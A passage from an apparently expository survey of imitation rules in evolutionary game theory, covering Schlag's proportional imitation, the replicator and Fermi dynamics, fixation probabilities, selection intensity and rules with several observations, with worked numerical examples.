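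Schlag shows that the rule avoids this problem when luck affects all strategies alike, so that each strategy's payoff is its own average plus noise from a common distribution. In games, luck comes from whom one meets. For this case, Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, finds that a strategy with a higher expected payoff need not grow faster under the rule, but a strategy still dies out if some other single strategy strictly dominates it.

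### Choosing among the improving rules

Many rules are improving, including useless ones such as "never switch", so the learner needs a further criterion. In a large population with random meetings, an improving rule that everybody uses raises the average payoff in each round by

$$\sum_{i<j} x_i x_j\,\sigma_{ij}\,(\pi_j - \pi_i)^2$$

No term is negative, so a larger $\sigma_{ij}$ never lowers the expected improvement, whatever the bandit and the population state. The learner should therefore make every $\sigma_{ij}$ as large as possible. When a user of one strategy got $\alpha$ and a user of the other got $\omega$, the two switching probabilities differ by $\sigma_{ij}(\omega-\alpha)$. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so $\sigma_{ij}$ can be at most $1/(\omega-\alpha)$. Schlag calls the rules that reach this limit for every pair *dominant*, since no other improving rule gives a higher expected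 improvement in any situation. It is surprising that such rules exist, and the result holds only for a single observation. *Which one should I imitate?* (Schlag 1996) shows that with two observations, no improving rule is best in every situation.

Several rules are dominant, including versions of two from the previous section. Copying out of dissatisfaction is dominant if the learner reconsiders with probability $(\omega-u)/(\omega-\alpha)$ after a payoff of $u$. Schlag calls this version the *proportional reviewing rule*. Imitation of success, which looks only at the role model's payoff $v$, is dominant if the learner copies with probability $(v-\alpha)/(\omega-\alpha)$. For the example with the safe and the risky strategy, the table shows how likely a user of one strategy is to switch under each of these rules after meeting a user of the other.

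| Rule | Safe to risky | Risky to safe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate if better | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Proportional imitation | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Proportional reviewing | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Copying by the role model's payoff alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The last three rules have the same expected improvement, so Schlag needs another criterion to choose among them. Proportional imitation with rate $1/(\omega-\alpha)$ is the only dominant rule that never copies someone who did worse. It therefore never lowers a learner's payoff in a bandit where each action always gives the same payoff. Schlag (1994), the first version of the paper, used this property to select the rule. Proportional imitation also requires the fewest switches and gives the smallest variance in the population's average payoff in the next round.

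These are good reasons to prefer proportional imitation, but they are weaker than the theorem. If a learner cannot observe other people's payoffs, as is often true of salaries, the reviewing rule is the only dominant rule available, and Schlag considers it the right rule there.

Agents can also follow this rule without deliberately randomizing. Schlag notes that Cabrales had derived the same behavior from uniformly distributed switching costs. If an agent copies whenever the payoff difference exceeds its current switching cost, its probability of switching is proportional to that difference.

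### From the best rule to the replicator equation

If everybody uses a dominant rule and observes a random role model, the share of strategy $i$ in a very large population changes from round $t$ to round $t+1$ as follows:

$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + x_i^t \sum_j x_j^t\,\frac{\pi_i - \pi_j}{\omega-\alpha} = x_i^t + x_i^t\,\frac{\pi_i - \bar{\pi}}{\omega - \alpha}$$

This is a discrete version of the replicator dynamics. In the example, when half the agents use the risky strategy, the average payoff is 0.35, and the share of that strategy rises from 0.5 to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.525$. Schlag proves that for any fixed number of rounds, a sufficiently large population stays close to this path with high probability. In a bandit, the best of the strategies present at the start eventually takes over. In a game, payoffs change with the shares, so a population that moves in steps of a whole round can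 overshoot an equilibrium.

All dominant rules lead to this equation, so the case for the replicator dynamics does not depend on the tie-breaker. It does depend on dominance, because a rule that is improving but not dominant can lead to different dynamics. Suppose that equal shares of agents use strategies paying 0, 0.5 and 1. Agents respond fully to payoff differences between the best and middle strategies, at a tenth of the full rate to those between the best and worst, and not at all to those between the middle and worst. This rule is improving, but the middle strategy shrinks by about 17% per round and the worst by only about 3%.

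Björnerstedt and Weibull, and Gale and colleagues, had already found individual rules that lead to the replicator equation. Schlag claims to be the first to derive it from behavior that agents choose because it is optimal for them. Which rule is optimal depends on what the agents can observe. The dominant rule would be "imitate if better" if the learner knew the expected payoffs of its own strategy and the role model's, and picking the best strategy at once, without imitating anybody, if it knew everything.

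### Competition between rules

A learner may never deliberate about rules. Perhaps people acquire their rules from others, and the more successful rules spread. Björnerstedt and Schlag (1996), in *On the Evolution of Imitative Behavior*, model this for bandits with two strategies. They apply the replicator dynamics to the rules, so that a rule becomes more common if its users earn more than average. In their model, selection among rules is infrequent compared with switching between strategies.

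They find that strictly improving rules, which raise the average payoff whenever the two strategies in use differ in expected payoff, are *neutrally stable* in every two-armed bandit. If nearly everyone uses such a rule, a small group with a different rule cannot gain a lasting advantage.

Schlag's working paper sketches the reason. If a rule isn't improving, then in some bandit not all of its users end up with the better strategy. Stubborn agents who always use that strategy then earn more, and their rule spreads. But if the common rule is strictly improving, its users adopt the better strategy before the stubborn agents become numerous, and both groups then earn the same.

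This supports the whole class of improving rules more than proportional imitation in particular. A rule with half the maximum rate is also neutrally stable, because selection among rules is too slow to put slow learners at much of a disadvantage. Stubborn agents can also survive in a bandit where their favorite strategy is best, and their only disadvantage is that they do badly in other bandits.

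The result does not automatically extend to games either. Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, give an example in which some agents inherit the rule of choosing the best reply to the previous period's population, while others inherit a fixed strategy. The optimizers need not drive out agents who play a dominated strategy.

### How much depends on the assumptions

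Without known payoff bounds, there is no useful improving rule. As the interval from $\alpha$ to $\omega$ grows, the maximum rate $1/(\omega-\alpha)$ falls towards zero, and if payoffs are unbounded, the only improving rules are those that leave the average payoff unchanged. In practice the learner has to guess the bounds, and if it allows for payoffs from 0 to 10 when they actually lie between 0 and 1, it learns at a tenth of the possible speed.

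Guessing too narrow an interval is worse. Suppose the learner believes that payoffs lie between 0 and 0.5, so it doubles its switching rate and switches for certain whenever the formula gives more than 1. If the risky strategy pays 1 with probability 0.35 and 0 otherwise, its expected payoff is still higher than the safe payoff of 0.3. But the learner now switches to it with probability 0.35 and away from it with probability $0.65 \times 0.6 = 0.39$. As the interval narrows further, proportional imitation turns into the rule "imitate if better".

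The units matter as well as the bounds. *Context-based Imitation and the Evolution of Behavioral Rules* (2023) points out that outcomes under proportional imitation depend on the payoff scale, while outcomes under imitate if better depend only on how payoffs rank. Someone who dislikes risk might value a payoff at its square root. The safe 0.3 is then worth about 0.55 and the risky strategy is still worth 0.4 on average, so proportional imitation favors the safe one. The imitate if better rule favors it on either scale. The case against that rule therefore holds only if the learner cares about the average payoff in the units used.

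The pairwise argument needs meetings to be equally likely in both directions, which fails whenever the users of some strategies are easier to see. If safe users are twice as visible as risky ones, switching towards the risky strategy still has weight 0.28, but switching away from it now has weight $2 \times 0.18 = 0.36$. The safe strategy then spreads even though it is worse and everyone copies in proportion to the payoff difference. In this example, the reversal happens once safe users are about 1.6 times as visible. Neighborhoods are less of a problem, because agents on a circle who look only at their neighbors can still use an improving rule. The replicator equation no longer describes them, though, because it requires random meetings.

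Requiring improvement in every bandit can slow learning. If payoffs involve no luck and differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a proportional imitator copies a better-off role model only one time in ten, while imitate if better switches immediately. A learner with good reason to think that luck plays little part should therefore use the faster rule. Schlag accepts this and notes that choosing a rule that isn't improving means letting good performance in some situations offset bad performance in others. The learner in this model also looks only one round ahead, so it gives no weight to trying a strategy now to learn something for later.

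Memory would help an individual considerably. If agents in the example compared averages of ten results instead of single results, the "imitate if better" rule would lead safe users to switch about 62% of the time and risky users about 17% of the time, so the better strategy would spread quickly. Models that use average payoffs effectively assume this kind of memory, because their agents play many games before they imitate, as *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) explains.

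A large population can do well without individual memory, however, since the strategies' shares reflect earlier results. Lazarsfeld and Alistarh (2023), in *Simple Opinion Dynamics for No-Regret Learning*, study memoryless agents who each exchange information with one random neighbor per round. For bandits with fixed probabilities, they prove that a population of $n$ agents agrees on the best strategy within a number of rounds that grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. The total payoff lost over those rounds, compared with using the best strategy from the start, stays bounded up to logarithmic factors.

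The final assumption is that payoffs stay fixed while agents learn. Schlag extends the analysis to two populations, such as buyers and sellers, whose members meet in random pairs. Within each round, a buyer faces fixed probabilities and so is in effect playing a bandit. Proportional imitation remains the best rule for a buyer who expects the sellers to keep their current strategies. It raises the buyers' expected payoff against those strategies, but the sellers will also have revised theirs by the next round.

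Within one population, the same rule can even make everybody worse off. Suppose agents meet in pairs and each can help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by 0.2 and raises the partner's by 0.5. An agent who doesn't help always earns 0.2 more than one who does, so helpers gradually copy non-helpers. Given what the others do, each switch raises the switcher's payoff by 0.2, but it lowers its partners' payoffs by 0.5 in total. The average payoff therefore falls towards zero from 0.3, its value when everyone helps.

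Squintani and Valimaki (2001) find a different problem in a contest whose conditions change from period to period, where short-sighted rules leave players miscoordinated for a positive fraction of the time.

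## What changes under the Fermi rule?

Many papers use a copying rule that gives the replicator dynamics only approximately. Under the *Fermi rule*, an agent observes one random role model and copies it with probability

$$p(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the role model's payoff minus the agent's own. The *selection intensity* $\beta$ sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. At $\beta = 0$ agents ignore payoffs and copy half the time. As $\beta$ grows, the curve approaches a step, and the rule turns into "imitate if better". The table shows the probability of copying for four values of $\beta$.

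| $\beta$ | Role model earns 1 less | 0.2 less | The same | 0.2 more | 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.450 | 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.354 | 0.5 | 0.646 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.99995 |

Under the Fermi rule, agents often copy someone who is doing worse, which never happens under proportional imitation, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes. In the two-standards game with 40% B-users, B's payoff is 0.2 higher than A's. At $\beta = 1$, A-users switch to B at a rate of 0.132 (as a share of the population per unit of time), and B-users switch to A at a rate of 0.108. B's net gain is 0.024, a tenth of the total switching rate.

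### Where the rule comes from

The name comes from physics, where the same curve gives the probability that a particle occupies a state of a given energy, and $1/\beta$ corresponds to the temperature.

Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, brought this kind of formula into the study of agents who interact with their neighbors, but those agents don't copy. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, describes the rule as a noisy best reply, in which an agent considers all strategies and is more likely to choose those with higher expected payoffs. With two strategies, the probability of choosing the better one is again $p(\Delta)$, but the agent can choose it without meeting anyone who uses it. If one strategy always has a payoff 1 higher than the other and $\beta = 1$, Blume's agents settle at 73% using the better one, whereas a large population of copiers moves towards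 100%.

The copying version appears in Szabó and Tőke's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998). Their players sit on a grid and either cooperate or defect. A randomly chosen player picks a random neighbor and copies it with the Fermi probability. Szabó and Tőke wrote the rule with a noise parameter $K = 1/\beta$, which they introduced "to permit irrational choices". They chose the rule partly because it suited their method of approximation.

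Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, applied the rule to populations in which anyone can meet anyone. They wanted a single model in which copying shifts from pure chance to strict imitation as $\beta$ rises.

None of these papers derives the rule from the interests of a learner, as Schlag did for proportional imitation. Schlag's theorem implies that the Fermi rule isn't improving, because net switching is not linear in the payoff difference. One can still interpret the rule as the imperfect perception Weibull describes, with errors that follow a logistic curve. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) derives the rule another way, by assuming that an agent with payoff $\pi$ has fitness $e^{\beta\pi}$ and adopts the role model's strategy with a probability equal to the role model's share of the pair's combined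 fitness.

### The equation for a large population

For any rule with one random role model, the mean dynamic depends only on the difference between the two rates of switching. Under the Fermi rule, that difference is

$$p(\Delta) - p(-\Delta) = \frac{e^{\beta\Delta}}{e^{\beta\Delta}+1} - \frac{1}{e^{\beta\Delta}+1} = \tanh\frac{\beta\Delta}{2}$$

The function tanh is nearly a straight line of slope one around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. If each agent revises once per unit of time on average, the mean dynamic is

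$$\dot{x}_i = x_i \sum_j x_j \tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_i - \pi_j)}{2}$$

When $\beta$ times the payoff difference is small, $\tanh(\beta\Delta/2)$ is close to $\beta\Delta/2$, and the equation becomes

$$\dot{x}_i \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,x_i\,(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$$

When $\beta$ times the payoff difference is small, the Fermi rule gives approximately the replicator equation at speed $\beta/2$. For a payoff difference of 1, this approximation overstates the speed by less than 0.1% when $\beta = 0.1$, by about 8% when $\beta = 1$, and by a factor of five when $\beta = 10$.

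The literature is inconsistent about whether the Fermi rule leads to the replicator equation. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) says that the Fermi process does not reproduce the equation in the limit of a large population, which is correct for a fixed $\beta$. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, illustrate convergence to the replicator equation with Fermi simulations at $\beta = 1$. Strictly, a large population in those simulations follows the tanh equation. The payoff difference at their starting point is 1.8, so the better strategy grows about 20% more slowly there than the replicator equation at speed $\beta/2$ implies.

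With two strategies, the curve changes only the speed, as it did for aspiration levels, so the population reaches the same equilibrium from the same start as under the replicator dynamics. The speed is limited because an agent has to meet a user of the better strategy before it can copy that strategy. If one strategy's payoff is always 1 higher, its rise from 10% to 90% of the population takes 88 revisions per agent at $\beta = 0.1$, 9.5 at $\beta = 1$ and 4.4 at $\beta = 10$. Raising $\beta$ further hardly shortens the rise.

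With three or more strategies, the shares can move in different directions. Suppose that 30% of agents earn 0, 60% earn 0.1 and 10% earn 1. The average payoff is 0.16, so the middle strategy shrinks under the replicator dynamics. Under the Fermi rule it shrinks at a rate of 2.7% when $\beta = 1$ but grows at a rate of 3.9% when $\beta = 10$:

$$0.3\tanh(0.5) - 0.1\tanh(4.5) \approx 0.139 - 0.100 = 0.039$$

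At low $\beta$, the large gap to the best strategy outweighs the small lead over the worst. At high $\beta$, the sizes of the gaps hardly matter, and a strategy's growth rate approaches the share of agents who earn less minus the share who earn more, here 30% minus 10%. The dynamic is still monotone at every positive $\beta$, but changing $\beta$ can alter the population's path, which may then end at a different equilibrium if the game has several stable ones.

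### The chance that a new strategy takes over

In a finite population, a better strategy can die out before it spreads. The Fermi rule makes the probability of this easy to calculate. Suppose that $k$ of $N$ agents use a new strategy, whose payoff is $\Delta_k$ higher than that of the old one. In each step, one random agent compares itself with another. The new strategy gains a user with probability $T_k^+$ and loses one with probability $T_k^-$:

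$$T_k^{\pm} = \frac{k}{N}\,\frac{N-k}{N}\;p(\pm\Delta_k)$$

The chance of meeting is the same in both directions, so it cancels from the ratio of backward to forward steps:

$$\frac{T_k^-}{T_k^+} = \frac{p(-\Delta_k)}{p(\Delta_k)} = \frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta_k}}{1+e^{\beta\Delta_k}} = e^{-\beta\Delta_k}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and an advantage of 1, the population takes about 90 steps backward for every 100 forward.

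The *fixation probability* is the chance that a strategy eventually takes over the whole population. Write $h_k$ for its value when $k$ agents use the new strategy. After one step the number of users is $k+1$, $k-1$ or still $k$, so

$$h_k = T_k^+ h_{k+1} + T_k^- h_{k-1} + (1 - T_k^+ - T_k^-)\,h_k$$

Rearranging gives

$$h_{k+1} - h_k = e^{-\beta\Delta_k}\,(h_k - h_{k-1})$$

Each additional user therefore raises the chance of success by $e^{-\beta\Delta_k}$ times as much as the user before. The first increase is $h_1$ itself, because a strategy with no users cannot spread, and all $N$ increases must add up to one. This gives the fixation probability of a single *mutant*, the first user of a new strategy:

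$$h_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \exp\bigl(-\beta \sum_{j=1}^{k} \Delta_j\bigr)}$$

If the new strategy has a constant advantage $d$, the terms form a geometric series:

$$h_1 = \frac{1 - e^{-\beta d}}{1 - e^{-\beta d N}}$$

With $N = 100$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 1$, this is $0.0952/0.99995$, or about 0.095. Under *neutral drift*, where payoffs have no influence and so every agent's strategy is equally likely to take over the population, it would be 0.01. The table gives the result for other values of $\beta$ in a population of 100.

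| $\beta$ | Single mutant whose strategy pays 1 more | Single mutant whose strategy pays 1 less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.000005 |
| 1 | 0.632 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | practically 0 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a better strategy that starts with one user disappears nine times out of ten. Starting with more users raises its chance of success to 63% with 10 users and 95% with 30. A larger population does not help, because the denominator is already close to one. The tanh equation predicts certain growth from any positive share, so it is a poor guide until a few dozen agents use the strategy.

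Pairwise proportional imitation gives a different result, even though it leads to the same replicator equation. If payoffs are steady, nobody ever copies a worse performer, so a single mutant with any constant advantage never loses ground and is certain to take over. If payoffs depend partly on luck, a better strategy can lose ground, because its users sometimes do worse than the agents they compare themselves with. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who imitate proportionally after a single round of play. The large-population equations predict endless cycles, but each finite group ends up on one strategy.

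The table also shows that "weak selection" can mean either that $\beta d$ is small or that $N\beta d$ is small. In the first case, the Fermi curve is almost straight over the relevant range and the replicator equation gives the average path. In the second, payoffs hardly influence which strategy takes over. With $N = 100$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 1$, only the first condition holds. The probability of copying in a single comparison is close to 1/2, yet the better mutant is about 20,000 times as likely to take over as the worse one.

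Papers also differ in how they define a step. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that if either member of a pair may copy the other, takeovers happen twice as fast. The fixation probabilities stay the same because the factor of two cancels from the ratio of step probabilities.

### Selection intensity and the payoff scale

Multiplying all payoffs by 10 has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 10, because the rule depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$. A value of $\beta$ therefore means nothing without the units of payoff. For example, $\beta = 1$ with payoffs in dollars is equivalent to $\beta = 0.01$ with payoffs in cents. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) notes that rescaling the payoffs changes the results of the Fermi rule but not those of a proportional rule that divides by the largest possible payoff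 difference.

The strength of selection at a given $\beta$ depends on whether payoffs are averaged or summed. Traulsen and Hauert average an agent's payoffs over its opponents, while Traulsen and colleagues sum them. In a population of 20, each agent has 19 opponents, so $\beta = 0.1$ with summed payoffs gives the same strength of selection as $\beta = 1.9$ with averaged payoffs. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, also sum payoffs and find that in a well-mixed population only the product of selection intensity and the average number of games per player matters.

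How much this affects a conclusion depends on the question. In a large, well-mixed population with two strategies, the equilibria are the same for all positive $\beta$. In small populations, and when agents copy only their neighbors, the value can decide the outcome:

- Traulsen and colleagues studied 20 agents in the snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the best reply to a defector and defecting the best reply to a cooperator. When about half the agents cooperated at the start, cooperation took over with a probability of about 15% at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 2% at $\beta = 0.1$.
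- On Szabó and Tőke's grid, mutual cooperation paid 1, and a defector who met a cooperator got a larger payoff, $b$. Cooperators survived until $b$ reached about 1.85 when $\beta$ was 10, but only until about 1.66 when $\beta$ was 2.

A modeler who cannot measure $\beta$ should therefore at least vary it. Measuring it is simple in principle, because the rule implies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\Delta$$

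If people copy a role model 73% of the time when that person earned two dollars more than they did, then $\beta$ is about 0.5 per dollar. Such data can also contradict the Fermi rule. The rule predicts that people copy an equally successful role model half the time, but people who are attached to their own strategy would do so less often.

$\beta$ can also differ between players and change over time. In *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (2009), each player has its own noise level, which others can copy separately from its strategy. Once everybody uses the same strategy, all payoffs are equal, so the noise levels spread only by chance.

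A high $\beta$ looks like a good thing for a learner when payoffs are steady. With realized payoffs it can make a population adopt the worse strategy. In the earlier example of a safe and a risky strategy, the risky one is ahead by 0.7 with probability 0.4 and behind by 0.3 with probability 0.6. Net switching towards it is therefore

$$0.4\tanh(0.35\beta) - 0.6\tanh(0.15\beta)$$

At $\beta = 1$ net switching is 0.045, so the risky strategy spreads, consistent with its higher expected payoff. Net switching becomes negative at $\beta \approx 4.9$ and is −0.144 at $\beta = 10$. At that point the tanh curve is almost flat for the big wins but not for the small losses, so agents underweight the size of the wins.

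Traulsen and colleagues suggest that random variation in payoffs might act like a change in $\beta$, and that the approximation improves as the variation narrows. This is roughly right when luck affects both strategies alike, because averaging over the luck flattens the curve but leaves the better strategy ahead. In the example, the strategies differ in how lucky their users can get, and no single positive $\beta$ applied to the expected payoffs would reproduce the reversal.

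### Ranking strategies when experimentation is rare

Copying alone eventually leaves a finite population with one strategy. Many applied papers therefore add *experimentation* (biologists call it mutation), where an agent occasionally tries a strategy without having seen anyone use it. The aim is then to find which strategy the population uses most of the time. This calculation is much simpler if experiments are so rare that each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears.

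Under that assumption, almost all of the population's time is spent in states where everybody uses the same strategy. The modeler calculates the fixation probability of a single mutant for each ordered pair of strategies. With $q$ strategies, an experiment in a population using $i$ leads to a takeover by $j$ with probability

$$\frac{h_1(i \to j)}{q-1}$$

since the experimenter is equally likely to try any of the other strategies. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. Its long-run distribution gives the proportion of time the population spends using each strategy, and hence a ranking.

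Traulsen and Hauert apply this method to a game in which cooperators pay into a common pool, defectors share the proceeds without paying, and loners stay out and earn a fixed income. Under very strong selection, a single defector always takes over a population of cooperators, and a single loner always takes over a population of defectors. A single cooperator among loners has nobody to cooperate with, so it earns the same as they do. A second cooperator is then as likely to appear as the first is to vanish, and two cooperators do better than the loners, so the single cooperator takes over with probability 1/2. Only half of all experiments try the one strategy that can take over, so an experiment ends cooperation with probability 1/2, defection with probability 1/2 and staying out with probability 1/4. The population cycles through these three states and remains twice as long in the last, so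 it spends 25% of its time in cooperation, 25% in defection and 50% staying out.

In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) use the method to rank eight strategies for firms that choose between two technologies and may commit in advance. They conclude that rewards lead to more coordination than punishments. Their comparisons of incentive budgets use 100 agents and $\beta = 0.1$, so it would be worth checking whether the ranking also holds at other selection intensities.

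The method works only if agents experiment very rarely, because otherwise new strategies appear before earlier ones have spread or died out. Traulsen and Hauert require the probability of experimenting in any revision to be far below $1/N^2$, which is one in 10,000 for a population of 100. In the earlier example, with $\beta = 0.1$, a strategy with an advantage of 1 needs 88 revisions per agent, or 8,800 in total, to rise from 10% to 90%. If agents experiment in 1% of revisions, about 88 experiments happen during that rise, and the population may contain many strategies at once. Ogbo and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that the approximation remains valid beyond the strict limit, but how far beyond depends on the game.

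The small-mutation method can fail badly when strategies do better while they are rare. Suppose a strategy's advantage falls evenly from 1 when hardly anyone uses it to −1 when almost everyone does. The population then stays near an even mixture. With 100 agents and $\beta = 1$, the formula for fixation times in Traulsen and Hauert's review implies that it would take tens of billions of revisions per agent for chance to eliminate one of the strategies. The small-mutation method predicts that the population spends half its time using only one strategy and half using only the other, although in practice an observer would always see both. Meeting the condition on $1/N^2$ does not prevent this error, because fixation times in such games grow exponentially with both $N$ and $\beta$.

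A ranking may also depend on two strategies earning exactly the same payoff. When Traulsen and Hauert add punishers, who cooperate and also pay to fine defectors, a population of 100 consists entirely of punishers 94% of the time. Ordinary cooperators earn the same as punishers when there are no defectors to fine, so a single cooperator takes over only by luck, with probability 1/100. If more frequent experimentation keeps a few defectors around, punishers earn less than ordinary cooperators because they pay to fine them, and cooperators displace punishers faster than they would by luck.

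Even when the approximation is accurate, the population may take too long to reach the long-run outcome for it to matter. Suppose that 100 agents each revise once a week and experiment once in 100,000 revisions, so that an experiment occurs about every 1,000 weeks. If each experiment introduces a strategy with an advantage of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, fewer than one in ten succeeds, and the population takes about 200 years on average to adopt the better strategy.

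## What changes when agents observe several others?

An agent who sees two role models could pick one at random and apply proportional imitation, ignoring the other. Schlag kept the rest of the setting the same and asked whether another improving rule could do better. One can, but only if one role model's result affects how readily the agent copies the other.

### The best rule for two observations

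Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The learner got $u$, and the two role models got $v$ and $w$. Under Schlag's *adjusted proportional imitation rule*, the learner copies the first with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(2-w)\,[v-u]_+$$

and the second with probability $\tfrac12(2-v)[w-u]_+$. Suppose the learner got 0.3 and the role models got 0.8 and 0.5. It copies the better one with probability 0.375 and the other with probability 0.12, and otherwise it stays as it is. If the second role model had got only 0.1, the learner would never copy that agent, but it would copy the first with probability 0.475 instead of 0.375.

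The factor $2-w$ arises because probabilities cannot exceed one. Schlag proves that in an improving rule, net switching must still be linear in the payoff differences, but the rate $\sigma$ for one comparison may now depend on the third agent's payoff. If the learner got 0 and both role models got 1, the two copying probabilities add up to $\sigma(1)$, so $\sigma(1)$ is at most 1. If the role models got $w$ and 1, the sum is $\tfrac12\sigma(1)w + \tfrac12\sigma(w)$, so $\sigma(w)$ can be at most $2-w$ when $\sigma(1)=1$. A learner that uses the same rate regardless of the third agent's payoff gains nothing from the second observation.

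No improving rule is best in every bandit, because a rule with a lower $\sigma(1)$ can have higher rates elsewhere. Schlag's example sets $\sigma$ to 2 when the third agent got at most 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. This rule beats the adjusted rule when payoffs are low, but agents stop switching when all payoffs are above 0.5. The adjusted rule is best only among the rules that never do worse than proportional imitation with one observation, so the case for it is more limited than the case for proportional imitation.

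In his 1999 version, Schlag selects among rules that lead a very large population to the best action in the long run. Here too, the learner must sometimes copy the second most successful agent in the sample, but is more likely to copy the most successful.

### Aggregate monotone dynamics

The population equation follows quickly. Each revising agent makes two comparisons with weight one half, and in each of them the third agent is a random member of the population, so the factor $2-w$ averages to $2-\bar{\pi}$. The positive parts combine as they did for pairwise proportional imitation, which gives

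$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + (2-\bar{\pi})\,(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})\,x_i^t$$

The factor $2-\bar{\pi}$ is absent when agents observe only one other, so a second observation nearly doubles the speed when the average payoff is close to 0 and adds almost nothing when it is close to 1. In the earlier example, where the safe strategy yields 0.3 and the risky one yields 1 with probability 0.4, the risky strategy takes 22 rounds to rise from 50% to above 90% under proportional imitation and 13 under the adjusted rule.

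This equation belongs to a class that Samuelson and Zhang defined in 1992. A dynamic is *aggregate monotone* if any mixture of strategies with a higher average payoff than another mixture also has a higher average growth rate. Monotonicity requires this only for single strategies. To rank all mixtures correctly, growth rates must be a rising linear function of payoffs, and because the shares always add up to one, the only possibility is

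$$\dot{x}_i = \lambda(x)\,x_i\,(\pi_i - \bar{\pi}), \qquad \lambda(x) > 0$$

The aspiration rule with $F(\pi)=\pi^2$ is monotone but not aggregate monotone. In that example, equal shares of the population earned 0, 0.6 and 1, and the strategy earning 0.6 shrank at a rate of 9%. An even mixture of the other two strategies earns less, 0.5 on average, but grows at an average rate of about 5%.

As in Weibull's variant of imitation of success, the factor $\lambda$ affects only the speed within one population, apart from the effects of moving in whole rounds. When two populations play against each other, it can also change the path.

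### Copying the best of the sample

Two rules extend "imitate if better" to several observations. Under *imitate the best*, the agent adopts the strategy that earned the highest payoff it has seen, including its own. Under *imitate the best average*, it averages the payoffs it has seen for each strategy and adopts the strategy with the highest average. Ellison and Fudenberg used the second rule to model word of mouth.

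Suppose every agent observes $m$ random others each round and imitates the best. In the example, an agent ends up with the risky strategy if at least one of the $m+1$ results is a win, or if all $m+1$ agents used the risky strategy and lost. With $x$ as the risky strategy's share and $\lambda$ now standing for its chance of winning, the next round's share is

$$x' = 1-(1-\lambda x)^{m+1} + \bigl((1-\lambda)x\bigr)^{m+1}$$

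At $\lambda = 0.4$ the risky strategy is better. With one observation it disappears, as it did under "imitate if better". With two, its share settles at 71%. With ten, its share jumps from 50% to 91% in the first round and then rises to 100%.

It is partly a coincidence that larger samples appear to correct the bias here. Each user observes $m$ others, and the risky strategy wins with probability $\lambda$. When the strategy is rare, a user who loses with it almost always switches to the safe one, because everyone else in the sample did better. A user who wins keeps it, and on average $m$ others see the win and copy it. Each risky user therefore leaves an average of $(m+1)\lambda$ risky users in the next round, so the strategy can spread from a small share if $\lambda$ is above $1/(m+1)$. This threshold is 50% with one observation, 33% with two and 9% with ten, whereas the correct threshold,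 at which the expected payoffs are equal, is 30%.

With two observations, the threshold is close to the safe strategy's payoff of 0.3, but there is still a gap, which Schlag uses to prove that neither rule is improving. If the risky strategy wins 32% of the time, it has the higher expected payoff, yet the safe strategy displaces it. Averaging doesn't help here because one win and one failure average 0.5, which still beats 0.3, so both rules lead to the same choices.

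### Considering role models one at a time

An agent can use a large sample without this bias. *Learning by Imitation when Playing the Field* (Ania, 2000) describes a rule from Schlag's later work with Hofbauer that applies imitation of success repeatedly. The agent looks at one role model and copies it with a probability equal to the role model's payoff (on a scale from 0 to 1). If it doesn't copy, it looks at the next one. If it copies none of the $k$ role models, it keeps its own strategy.

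The agent turns down a random role model with probability $1-\bar{\pi}$, so it reaches the $s$-th role model with probability $(1-\bar{\pi})^{s-1}$. Adding up the chances of copying strategy $i$ at each step, and including the agents who keep it, gives

$$x_i' = x_i + \frac{1-(1-\bar{\pi})^k}{\bar{\pi}}\,(\pi_i-\bar{\pi})\,x_i$$

For $k=1$ the fraction is 1. For $k=2$ it is $2-\bar{\pi}$, so the population changes exactly as it does under the adjusted proportional rule, though individuals switch for different reasons. As $k$ grows, the equation approaches $x_i' = x_i\pi_i/\bar{\pi}$, a discrete form of the replicator dynamics proposed by the biologist John Maynard Smith.

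The dynamic is aggregate monotone for every $k$, because the probability of copying is linear in each payoff the agent observes. Observing more agents speeds up the dynamic, but the gain soon levels off. At an average payoff of 0.35, the population changes 1.65 times as fast with two observations as with one, 2.82 times as fast with ten, and at most 2.86 times as fast with any number.

### Matching pennies

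The extra factor matters most in a game without a stable equilibrium. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the coins agree, the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ, and the other player gets 0. If the mismatchers mostly show heads, the matchers should too, but then the mismatchers should switch to tails. The only Nash equilibrium is for half of each population to show heads.

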